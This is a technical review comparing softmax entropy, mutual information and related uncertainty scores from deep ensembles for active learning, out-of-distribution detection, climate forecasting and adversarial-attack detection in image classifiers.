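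Softmax entropy also did worse than mutual information on CIFAR-10, where the researchers started with 1,000 labelled photos and added 500 at a time up to 20,000. Unlike Hofman and colleagues, none of these experiments included an ensemble trained on randomly selected examples as a control, so some of the ensemble's lead probably came from better predictions rather than a better choice of examples.

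### Out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR

To test out-of-distribution detection, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a larger architecture, Wide-ResNet-28-10, separately on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The out-of-distribution images came from SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and, for the networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over 25 runs.

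| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy, one network | Predictive entropy, five networks | Mutual information, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.5 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

When networks were trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information beat softmax entropy on all three sets of unfamiliar images. On SVHN, it halved the share of wrongly ranked pairs, from 5.6% to 2.8%. When networks were trained on CIFAR-100, its advantage shrank to 1.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On SVHN, it scored 0.4 points lower than softmax entropy, but this difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty in the mutual information result (±1.5), so it is best read as a tie.

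Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other architectures, bringing the total to 25 combinations of architecture, training set and unfamiliar images. Mutual information had a higher AUROC than softmax entropy in 22 of them, but the size of the lead varied a lot. With training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN, the lead was 0.3 points for ResNet-50 and 5.2 points for VGG-16, the largest lead on SVHN. VGG-16 also had the worst loss, with mutual information 4.7 points below softmax entropy on SVHN after training on CIFAR-100.

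Predictive entropy did slightly better still, beating softmax entropy in 24 of the 25 combinations. Mutual information beat predictive entropy in only 10. Earlier studies had also found predictive entropy to be better, and Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of ambiguous images in curated datasets. On such data, subtracting the members' average entropy to get mutual information may discard useful information, because the members' entropies tend to be higher on unfamiliar photos.

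*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) points to another weakness. It treated CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. A deep ensemble produced larger disagreements than the paper's own less resource-intensive method, but they were spread more evenly across familiar and unfamiliar images. Disagreement on familiar images hurts detection even when disagreement on unfamiliar images is large, because AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked.

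The same paper also tested selective classification, in which a system declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the standard uses of the entropy decomposition. But in the experiment, the maximum class probability was better than mutual information at identifying likely mistakes. Classifiers make mistakes on ambiguous images as well as on unfamiliar ones. Mutual information is designed to ignore ambiguity, which helped in the dirty pool but makes it worse at identifying mistakes on ambiguous images.

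### Five networks against one

In all these comparisons, softmax entropy comes from one network and mutual information from three or five. An ensemble may score better because its members disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and mutual information measures this disagreement. But averaging several networks also cancels some of the random errors in each one, which can improve the score even without measuring disagreement.

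The second effect could be large. Suppose that softmax entropy is normally distributed among both familiar and unfamiliar images, that a single network has an AUROC of 94.4%, and that 40% of the variance within each group is specific to the network and independent across networks. Averaging the softmax entropies of five networks would cut that part of the variance to a fifth, and the total variance to 68% of its original value. The AUROC would rise to about 97.3%, slightly above the 97.2% that mutual information achieved on SVHN. Real entropies aren't normally distributed, and nobody has established that the share is 40%, but averaging alone could in principle account for the whole gain on SVHN.

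Average member entropy is the obvious control because it uses all five networks but contains no term for disagreement. If it scored as well as mutual information, the gain would come from averaging. If it scored no better than one network's softmax entropy, the gain would probably come from disagreement. The main tables of Mukhoti and colleagues report predictive entropy and mutual information but omit average member entropy, although computing the first two already involves computing it. Readers can't work out its AUROC from the other two AUROCs, because predictive entropy equals mutual information plus average member entropy for each image, but the AUROCs don't add up in this way. Other experiments do include this control.

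Single networks can also do better than the one in the tables. Mukhoti and colleagues use spectral normalisation, a constraint on the weights, to keep features apart. Their appendix reports that it raised the AUROC of softmax entropy from 77.4% to 85.4% for a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN. Mutual information scored 77.0% with an ensemble of five networks trained without the constraint. When the training set was CIFAR-10, the constraint made little difference, and it slightly lowered the score on SVHN. Because a change to the training procedure can affect the score more than the choice of measure does, comparing one ordinary network with five ordinary networks cannot settle which measure is better.

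Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that how much an ensemble's members disagree also depends on batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout rate and initialisation, and that practitioners usually choose these settings without considering diversity. Too much regularisation, for example, usually makes an ensemble overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. So there is no reason to expect the members of an ordinary ensemble to disagree by the right amount.

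Their remedy adjusts the two kinds of uncertainty separately after training. One constant divides every member's class scores, as in temperature scaling. Another scales the distance of each member's scores from the ensemble mean. Suppose one network scores cat 2 points above dog and another scores them equally, so the mean margin is 1. Doubling each margin's distance from that mean changes the margins from 2 and 0 to 3 and −1, and raises the mutual information from 0.090 to 0.282. This changes nothing where the members agree. The method picks the pair of constants that gives the lowest loss on held-out data.

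On text-classification tasks, this method reduced the loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. A five-member ensemble adjusted this way could outperform ensembles of up to 50 members whose total uncertainty had been rescaled with one constant. These results concern the quality of the predicted probabilities and do not compare mutual information with softmax entropy as scores. However, they suggest that disagreement between ensemble members provides additional information, since treating it separately improved predictions from the same networks.

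### Noisy data: forecasts of El Niño

Unlike digits blended by a computer, climate forecasting has a natural source of ambiguity. The ocean and atmosphere are chaotic, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained deep ensembles to forecast the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, an irregular cycle of warming and cooling in the tropical Pacific. Each network took three months of data on sea-surface temperature, ocean heat and wind, and output probabilities for four classes, from La Niña (cold) to El Niño (warm), for each of the next 24 months. The data came from climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100, with strong warming in the later decades.

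The researchers trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, the first on simulated years up to 1949, the second up to 2024 and the third up to 2098. Forecasts two years ahead were right a little more than a third of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so aleatoric uncertainty was high. The researchers measured disagreement by the variance of the class probabilities, which Smith and Gal analysed and which is closely related to mutual information. They compared this variance with average member entropy.

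As the simulated climate warmed, the forecasts got worse, and disagreement began to rise around 2040. It rose much more in the two ensembles that had not been trained on the later climate. Average member entropy was an inconsistent warning sign. It rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead but fell beyond about ten months, so at that range the typical network became slightly more confident as it became less accurate. Averaged over all 24 months, entropy hardly changed.

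Both quantities in this comparison come from the same 100 networks, which avoids the problem of comparing five networks with one. Average member entropy is also the expected softmax entropy of one randomly chosen network. Averaging over more networks could not have made it perform as well as mutual information, because averaging over 100 had already left little random error. For this kind of gradual change in noisy data, the advantage of mutual information therefore came from measuring disagreement between networks rather than from averaging.

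Disagreement was a better indicator of unfamiliar conditions than of how much those conditions worsened the forecasts. It grew most for forecasts a few months ahead, whereas the relative increase in loss was larger at five to ten months. Forecasts that started from La Niña conditions worsened the most, yet disagreement rose by similar amounts for all starting conditions. McAfee and Barnes also note that disagreement cannot reveal a change that leaves the distribution of inputs the same. If the same ocean temperatures started leading to different outcomes, all 100 networks could still agree on forecasts that were no longer right.

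## When does softmax entropy do better than mutual information?

In the El Niño forecasts, disagreement between networks rose as the climate became unfamiliar, while average member entropy hardly changed. On large photographs, by contrast, Xia and Bouganis (2022) found in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the softmax entropy of one network detected unfamiliar images much better than the mutual information of five networks. They also report average member entropy, the control missing from the CIFAR tables.

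### Nine collections of unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks with different random seeds on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. A single network classified 81% of the test photos correctly on average, and the ensemble classified 84%. They then tested the networks on nine out-of-distribution collections, none of which shares a class with the training set. Near-ImageNet-200 contains photos from similar ImageNet classes, iNaturalist contains photos of wild species, and Textures contains close-ups of surfaces. Some collections, such as microscope images of colorectal cancer and squares of random pixels, look nothing like the training photos.

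The comparison also included energy, which uses the class scores before the softmax:

E = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ)

where vₖ is the score for class k. Energy is low when at least one class has a high score, and a detector treats high energy as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Unlike softmax entropy, energy depends on the overall level of the scores. Scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 10, so the softmax entropy is 0.37 in both cases. But the energies are −2.1 and −12.1, so the detector would consider the first photo more suspicious.

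The table shows the FPR@95 in percent, for which lower is better. The single-network figures are averages over the five networks.

| Score | Mean of all nine | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | Textures | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 62.1 | 82.3 | 59.2 | 53.8 | 41.1 |
| Mutual information, five networks | 78.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 61.9 | 88.7 |
| Predictive entropy, five networks | 58.0 | 80.9 | 57.2 | 44.9 | 36.2 |
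| Average member entropy, five networks | 57.5 | 80.4 | 52.3 | 48.0 | 34.5 |
| Energy, one network | 47.7 | 82.6 | 46.2 | 32.7 | 9.9 |
| Energy, averaged over five networks | 43.4 | 80.5 | 40.1 | 27.1 | 4.5 |

Mutual information did worse than one network's softmax entropy on eight of the nine collections. Its FPR@95 on iNaturalist was 90.1%, close to the 95% that random scores would give, so it was almost useless at that threshold.

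The gap is smaller in AUROC, where mutual information averaged 83.5% and single-network entropy 86.0%. AUROC covers every threshold, while FPR@95 uses only the one that catches 95% of true positives. FPR@95 therefore matters more when nearly every true positive must be caught, and mutual information did much worse on it.

The experiment used only one architecture and one ensemble, so the exact figures might differ with others. But the difference on iNaturalist is about 31 points, much larger than two standard deviations of the single-network result (3.5 points).

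Earlier studies had shown signs of this weakness. Mukhoti and colleagues cite Malinin and Gales (2018), *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, for evidence that predictive entropy can detect out-of-distribution inputs better than mutual information. That paper tested detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is only a partial precedent because it concerns predictive entropy rather than the softmax entropy of one network. Xia and Bouganis note that a 2021 study by Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales had also found that mutual information did poorly at the scale of ImageNet. Few researchers were making the comparison, however. Mukhoti and colleagues list a selection of recent papers that detect out-of-distribution inputs by entropy or confidence, and only two of them examined mutual information.

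### Cancelling the errors of separate detectors

Averaging softmax entropy over the ensemble's members, instead of using one network's, lowered the mean FPR@95 from 62.1% to 57.5%. Predictive entropy, which adds mutual information to this average, had an FPR@95 of 58.0%. So in this experiment, averaging accounted for the ensemble's entire advantage over one network in mean FPR@95. Predictive entropy had a slightly higher AUROC than average member entropy, 88.2% against 88.1%. Averaging also improved energy, although averaged energy doesn't measure disagreement either.

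Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as a separate detector that sorts images into familiar and unfamiliar. The detectors make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores can correct some of those mistakes. To make this precise, they convert each network's uncertainty score into a probability that the image is unfamiliar. They use the same linear formula for every network, so averaging the scores is equivalent to averaging the probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithmic loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average loss of the separate detectors.

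Suppose one detector gives a ferret photo a 0.9 probability of being unfamiliar, and another gives it 0.3. Their losses are −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and −ln 0.3 = 1.204, which average 0.655. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.6, which has a lower loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.511.

This inequality applies only to the logarithmic loss, so it doesn't guarantee a better AUROC or FPR@95. It also compares the ensemble only with its average member, so the best single detector could still beat the ensemble. The networks still have to differ, because averaging five identical detectors would give the same result as using one. But on this account the differences are errors to average out, and their size on a given image need not indicate whether the image is unfamiliar.

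For detection, the choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. A single network scored with energy had a mean FPR@95 of 47.7%, about ten percentage points lower than five networks scored with average entropy. On Near-ImageNet-200, however, a single network's AUROC was 76.0% with energy and 78.2% with softmax entropy.

### Disagreement at a given level of entropy

Mutual information could do poorly on its own and still add useful information to entropy. To check this, Xia and Bouganis compared familiar and unfamiliar images that had the same average member entropy. The distributions of mutual information were similar for the two groups. On Textures, mutual information was slightly higher for the unfamiliar images, and predictive entropy did better than average member entropy. Mutual information also varied much less than average member entropy, so it had little influence on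 their sum, which is predictive entropy.

Many unfamiliar images had high average member entropy but low mutual information. Xia and Bouganis explain that members can disagree strongly only if they make confident predictions. With two classes, this follows from the entropy identity, but with 200 classes the limit is much looser. Predictive entropy can reach ln 200, or 5.30, and the mutual information of five members cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61, so average member entropy lowers the maximum mutual information only when it is above 3.69. Five networks could each spread their probability evenly over a separate set of 40 classes, which would give an average member entropy of 3.69 and the highest possible mutual information. Real networks presumably spread theirs over much the same classes, such as several similar breeds of dog. If so, the low mutual information results from how networks trained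 on the same data behave and could not have been predicted from the identity alone.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the same idea on more ensembles. They trained ten on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks. Their shifted test photos belonged to the same classes as the training data but came from new collections or had artificial corruptions such as blur and fog. They mainly measured disagreement by the variance of the class probabilities, summed over classes. This variance satisfies an identity like the one for entropy, with U(p) = 1 − Σₖ p(k)² as the measure of uncertainty:

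U of the average prediction = variance + average U of the members

For members that output (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), the three terms are 0.48, 0.08 and 0.40.

The ensemble's variance was higher on the shifted photos than on the familiar ones, as the usual account of ensembles predicts. But when Abe and colleagues compared photos with the same average member uncertainty, the difference shrank to only a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. Members disagreed more on the shifted photos because individual networks were uncertain about more of them, and each network's own outputs already showed that uncertainty.

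Abe and colleagues also asked whether a better single network could provide the same benefit as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network of similar overall performance. For each photo, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18's Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar photos and 0.76 on shifted ones. An ensemble's variance, which measures disagreement among its members, equals the amount by which averaging improves on their mean Brier score. Disagreement therefore tends to be high on photos where a larger network would also do better. Since the larger network improves without any new data, disagreement may partly reflect the limits of a small network rather than a lack of data.

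Abe and colleagues did not test new classes, so their results are weak evidence about how an ensemble would handle a new class such as a ferret. Xia and Bouganis did test new classes, but with only one ensemble. The pattern also doesn't hold for all ensembles, since the members' own uncertainty could not have explained the rise in disagreement in the El Niño forecasts. Abe and colleagues also showed that exact Bayesian inference does produce higher variance on unfamiliar data at the same level of noise. This suggests that the problem comes partly from using a deep ensemble to approximate the posterior, as well as from measuring disagreement.

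### Why softmax entropy often rises on unfamiliar images

Softmax entropy ranked most pairs of images correctly in all these experiments, even though the training loss does not require a network to be uncertain about an unfamiliar image. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) identify two side effects of ordinary training that make softmax confidence track epistemic uncertainty: the decision boundaries have an approximately optimal structure, and deep networks filter their inputs.

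A simplified cat-or-dog network shows how filtering could work. Suppose one feature responds to pointed ears and another to long muzzles. The cat score is three times the first feature, and the dog score is three times the second. A clear photo of a cat has feature values of 1 and 0, so its scores are 3 and 0 and its softmax entropy is 0.191. A photo of a bridge has little of either feature. If both values are 0.1, the scores are equal and the entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two classes. The entropy is high for the bridge because the network has learned features that bridges lack.

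A network may therefore respond quite differently to an ordinary photo from an unrelated source than to the extreme inputs in the ReLU theorem. But filtering fails when the network maps an unfamiliar object to the features of a known class (feature collapse).

Even when these effects help, softmax confidence works only moderately well. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that feature density detected unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence in Pearce and colleagues' experiments too.

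### Hedging and clashing members

The entropy identity is consistent with the results from both sides. In this example, the cat-or-dog ensemble has two members and was trained on many images of cats in poor light but none of ferrets.

| Photo | Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
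| Cat in poor light | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.059 |

Average member entropy is higher for the ferret than for the cat, so it ranks the two photos correctly. Either network's entropy would also do so alone, since member 1 has entropies of 0.673 for the ferret and 0.199 for the cat, and member 2 has 0.673 and 0.611. Mutual information ranks the photos the wrong way round because the two networks give similar, uncertain probabilities for the ferret but differ more in the probabilities they give for the cat.

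The sphynx from the earlier example has the same predictive entropy as the ferret, but the members disagree on it, so nearly all of that entropy (0.637) is mutual information. An unfamiliar input can raise predictive entropy by making the members less confident, which raises average member entropy, or by making them disagree, which raises mutual information.

When two photos differ in predictive entropy, the identity implies that average member entropy ranks the unfamiliar photo higher if and only if its lead in predictive entropy is greater than its lead in mutual information. The ferret's predictive entropy is 0.229 higher than that of the cat in poor light, and its mutual information is 0.039 lower, so average member entropy ranks the pair correctly. The sphynx's predictive entropy is also 0.229 higher than the cat's, but its mutual information is 0.578 higher, so average member entropy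 ranks that pair incorrectly. Proposition 5.2 does not count against softmax entropy for the ferret and the cat, because their predictive entropies differ and the ferret has the lower mutual information.

Mutual information also does worse when ensemble members disagree about familiar photos, which probably happens more on difficult datasets. It beat softmax entropy on CIFAR-10, where a single network was 96% accurate, but its lead mostly disappeared on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 80%. On ImageNet-200, where accuracy was 81%, its AUROC was on average 2.5 points lower than softmax entropy's. Networks that are almost always right agree on nearly all familiar photos, so disagreement about an unfamiliar one stands out. The pattern is plausible but not established, because there are only three training sets, and they also differ in image size, number of classes and test collections.

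### ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O was the exception among the nine collections. It consists of photos of objects outside the ImageNet classes, chosen because a trained ResNet made confident predictions on them. Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information had an AUROC of 79.4% and an FPR@95 of 73.6% on ImageNet-O, compared with 76.5% and 80.2% for single-network entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues found the same order with ensembles of three networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

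| Architecture | Softmax entropy, one network | Predictive entropy, three networks | Mutual information, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 55.5 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 58.0 |
| VGG-16 | 50.5 | 51.9 | 56.6 |

Softmax entropy did no better than chance here. Mutual information was five to eight points better, but would still rank more than 40% of pairs incorrectly.

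The choice of photos largely explains this result. Choosing photos on which a network is confident removes many of the cases that softmax entropy would have caught. Other networks with a similar architecture are likely to be confident about many of the same photos, though they may not always predict the same class. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members' higher confidence allows them to disagree more. They see a similar effect in machine translation, where Malinin and Gales (2021) found that disagreement could reveal when a model was overconfidently copying an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it.

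On ImageNet-O, mutual information can catch some of the confident errors that a single network misses, and those errors are the most likely to mislead a user. But the dataset doesn't show how often mutual information would do better on a typical stream of unfamiliar photos.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

All these comparisons assume that a good measure of uncertainty should detect unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier's output indicates how uncertain it is about which known class to choose, not whether the input came from the training distribution. Training on only cats and dogs doesn't require a classifier to learn to recognize inputs from outside that distribution. Malinin and Gales (2018) had already made a related distinction, treating the mismatch between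 training and test data as a source of uncertainty separate from noise in the data and uncertainty about the model's parameters.

Li and colleagues show that a network can be uncertain about the label of a familiar image and confident about an image from outside its training distribution. Many ImageNet photos contain objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their labels is reasonable. Scores based on one network's output separated these photos from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Images of striped surfaces from the Textures dataset got much the same scores as ordinary ImageNet photos. Across 14 models and several image collections, thresholds on single-network scores such as entropy and energy that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

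Mutual information is supposed to help with ambiguous photos, but Li and colleagues object that it still measures uncertainty about the class label. Their main argument is that with unlimited training data, the posterior would concentrate on one setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would vanish. Mutual information would then be zero even for out-of-distribution inputs, such as photos of ferrets. Li and colleagues conclude that a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty could not solve out-of-distribution detection.

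To illustrate this, they took the features of a trained ResNet-18 and fitted only a new last layer to classify images as airplanes, dogs or trucks. They approximated the posterior over that layer's weights with a Gaussian. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a deterministic network.

The argument is convincing for a last layer on fixed features, because enough examples can determine all of its weights. It is weaker for a deep ensemble, in which every layer varies. Even with unlimited training photos of cats and dogs, two flexible networks could agree on all such photos and still disagree about ferrets. More data would then make detection worse if disagreement fell faster on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Mutual information on familiar CIFAR-10 photos fell sharply as the training set grew, which would help detection if disagreement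 on unfamiliar photos fell by less. The last-layer experiment doesn't test this, because it held the features fixed and scored images by the highest class probability of the averaged prediction rather than by mutual information.

Li and colleagues are more convincing when they separate unfamiliarity from uncertainty, and one of their examples shows that confidence about an unfamiliar input isn't always a fault. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of the familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of those from SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs for the same task. This is a complete failure at out-of-distribution detection. But if BART classifies most of the SNLI pairs correctly, its confidence is justified and there is little epistemic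 uncertainty to measure.

Xia and Bouganis therefore show that softmax entropy was better at finding images of new classes in their experiment, but not that it is the better measure of epistemic uncertainty, a question they deliberately leave aside. The same caution applies to mutual information's lead in out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR-10, but not to its lead in active learning.

The most direct way to recognise ferrets as neither cats nor dogs is to add a third class for everything else. Li and colleagues tested this with a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

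## Do the measures hold up against inputs designed to fool the model?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model fail. For instance, an altered photo of a dog can look unchanged to a person while a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. In experiments, researchers usually cap the change to each pixel's value at a small fixed amount. None of the unfamiliar photos discussed so far were altered to defeat the classifier. Even the photos in ImageNet-O, which were selected because they fooled a network, were left unaltered.

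The softmax entropy of a single network offers little protection, because an attack that pushes the probability of the wrong class towards 1 also pushes the entropy towards 0. Mutual information looked more promising.

### Why disagreement might expose an attack

An attacker who alters an input to fool one network exploits that network's particular weights. Networks trained from other seeds have different weights, so the same alteration may not affect them in the same way. For example, a photo of a dog altered to fool one member of a five-member ensemble may not fool the other four.

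| Photo of a dog | Probability of cat, members 1 to 5 | Softmax entropy, member 1 | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.05 for all five | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| Altered, fools only member 1 | 0.99, then 0.05 for the other four | 0.056 | 0.549 | 0.379 |
| Altered, fools all five | 0.99 for all five | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

If the alteration fools only member 1, that network's entropy falls while the ensemble's mutual information rises sharply. But the ensemble's average still favours dog, so the attack on the ensemble fails. To get a confident wrong answer from the ensemble, an attacker has to move the average. Once the average probability of cat reaches 0.98, predictive entropy is 0.098, and mutual information cannot exceed it. Mutual information is therefore most useful for detecting attacks that fool only some members.

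Smith and Gal acknowledged this limit but were optimistic for a more general reason. They hypothesized that adversarial images lie away from natural images, in regions where training does not constrain the network, so a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be high on them. To compare measures, they mixed pairs of MNIST digits. Mixing the digits' codes in an autoencoder gave plausible but ambiguous digits, while mixing their pixels gave overlaid shapes unlike anything in the training data. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of mixture, but mutual information peaked only for the overlaid shapes. This supports using mutual information to find unnatural images, but none of the mixtures were adversarial, so the experiment doesn't test whether adversarial examples are unnatural in the same sense.

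### Three attacks on a cat-or-dog classifier

For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal took a ResNet trained on ImageNet and retrained its final part to tell cats from dogs. They ran the same weights as a deterministic network, with dropout off, and again with dropout on, averaging 20 passes. The task was to separate manipulated photos from a mixture of ordinary photos and photos with random noise. The table gives the AUROC in percent for manipulations that changed each pixel by at most 5 of its 255 brightness levels.

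| Attack | Softmax entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 43.9 | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| Repeated steps | 32.2 | 7.1 | 72.8 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 34.7 | 4.8 | 65.7 |

Only mutual information beat chance. Doubling the limit to 10 levels left the order unchanged.

An AUROC far below 50% still contains information. Under the second attack, predictive entropy ranked 92.9% of the pairs wrongly, so a detector that flagged unusually *low* entropy would have had an AUROC of 92.9%, well above that of mutual information. An attacker could get around such a detector by settling for a more ordinary level of confidence. Still, entropy was related to these attacks, and its AUROC was low because they made the network so confident.

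Smith and Gal do not claim that dropout is a convincing defence, but they write that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones. This fits poorly with their own figures, in which the second attack changed the label on 90% of photos with dropout on and 76% with it off.

Smith and Gal also looked for gaps in the uncertainty of a dropout network trained on MNIST. They compressed each digit to two numbers, decoded points from across the resulting plane into images, and computed the network's uncertainty about each image. Some regions produced nonsense shapes that the network confidently classified as digits, including one as a 2. They called these regions "holes" and suggested that attackers could exploit them. Combining several dropout networks with different initialisations removed some of the holes, which favours ensembles, but they did not test the combination against attacks.

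Later papers took up Smith and Gal's argument for mutual information. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) considered mutual information as a score for detecting adversarial inputs and approximated it by the variance of the sampled predictions. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, cites Smith and Gal when listing adversarial detection among the uses of ensemble disagreement, but argues that this disagreement mostly reflects the training procedure.

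### Errors in the original experiment

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found mistakes in Smith and Gal's published code that made the detector look better than it was. When creating the noisy photos, the code clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255. This made the noisy photos nearly identical, and their mutual information was very small. The code also left some layers in training mode, so an image's output depended on the other images processed with it. Since the code processed clean, noisy and manipulated photos separately, the detector could partly respond to the batch instead of the image. The attack software also applied softmax to outputs that were already probabilities, which weakened the attacks.

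By a rough calculation, the noisy photos alone could raise the AUROC well above chance. Suppose that half of the harmless images were noisy and that these always had lower mutual information than the manipulated ones, while the detector ranked manipulated and clean photos at random. The AUROC would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, slightly above the best figure in the table.

After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than random, and that mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. A stronger attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector. The main experimental support for using mutual information to detect attacks therefore no longer holds.

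### Unaware and informed attackers

An unaware attacker tries only to change the label, while an informed attacker knows which uncertainty measure the detector uses and optimizes the alteration to produce both a wrong label and low uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tried both attacks on several Bayesian approximations, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior. It is too slow for large networks, so they used it on a network with only 100,000 parameters.

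Half of the test images were clean and half manipulated. The system rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy, and Feng and colleagues scored it by its average accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier gets all clean images right and all manipulated ones wrong, random rejection scores 50%. Rejecting every manipulated image first scores about 85%, and rejecting every clean image first scores about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly until half the images are rejected, when it actually follows a curve.) The score can be a little higher if some manipulated images still get the right label.

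| Method and dataset | Unaware, one step | Unaware, repeated steps | Informed, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MNIST | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, MNIST | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Fashion-MNIST | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, Fashion-MNIST | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |

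Uncertainty was useful against the one-step attack. With repeated steps, even an attacker unaware of the uncertainty measure usually made the system reject clean images before manipulated ones. An attacker who keeps raising the probability of the wrong class also lowers predictive entropy, even without aiming to. Knowing the measure made the attack only slightly stronger in most settings and did not strengthen it on MNIST with dropout. A detector that catches a weak attack may therefore fail against a stronger one, even if neither attack targets the detector.

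Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above 50% on MNIST under the informed attack, so a better approximation of the posterior may help somewhat. It fell below 50% on Fashion-MNIST.

These experiments used predictive entropy throughout, because Feng and colleagues had seen no advantage in mutual information when they corrected the earlier code. That is a weak reason to leave it out, since the earlier experiment used dropout only in the retrained final part of one network. When an attack drives predictive entropy to nearly 0, mutual information must also be nearly 0. But it is nearly 0 for many clean photos too, and a detector depends on whether attacked or clean photos have the lower values. The table therefore makes it doubtful that mutual information would have worked, but does not rule it out.

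Feng and colleagues also attacked out-of-distribution detection, which bears more directly on epistemic uncertainty. They altered only the unfamiliar images, to lower the model's uncertainty about them. For dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the detection score fell from 77.5% to 15.3%, close to its minimum. An attacker could similarly make a cat-or-dog app confident about a ferret. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zeng and colleagues that also broke the out-of-distribution detection of deep ensembles.

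### Corrupting uncertainty while the label stays the same

An attacker can also distort a model's confidence without changing any of its predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered a model's confidence in its correct predictions and raised its confidence in its mistakes, discarding any change that would have altered a label. Suppose the app gives a tabby (0.95, 0.05) and calls a sphynx a dog with (0.45, 0.55). After the attack, the outputs might be (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). The labels are the same, so monitoring the app's error rate would not reveal the attack, but a user who keeps only the more confident prediction now keeps the wrong one.

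Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet. They measured the error rate among the predictions a system keeps, averaged over all confidence thresholds. The attacker in the table had full access to the model, and the limits are fractions of the full brightness range.

| Model and confidence score | No attack | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50, softmax probability | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
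| Five ResNet-50s, mean softmax probability | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, mean softmax probability | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
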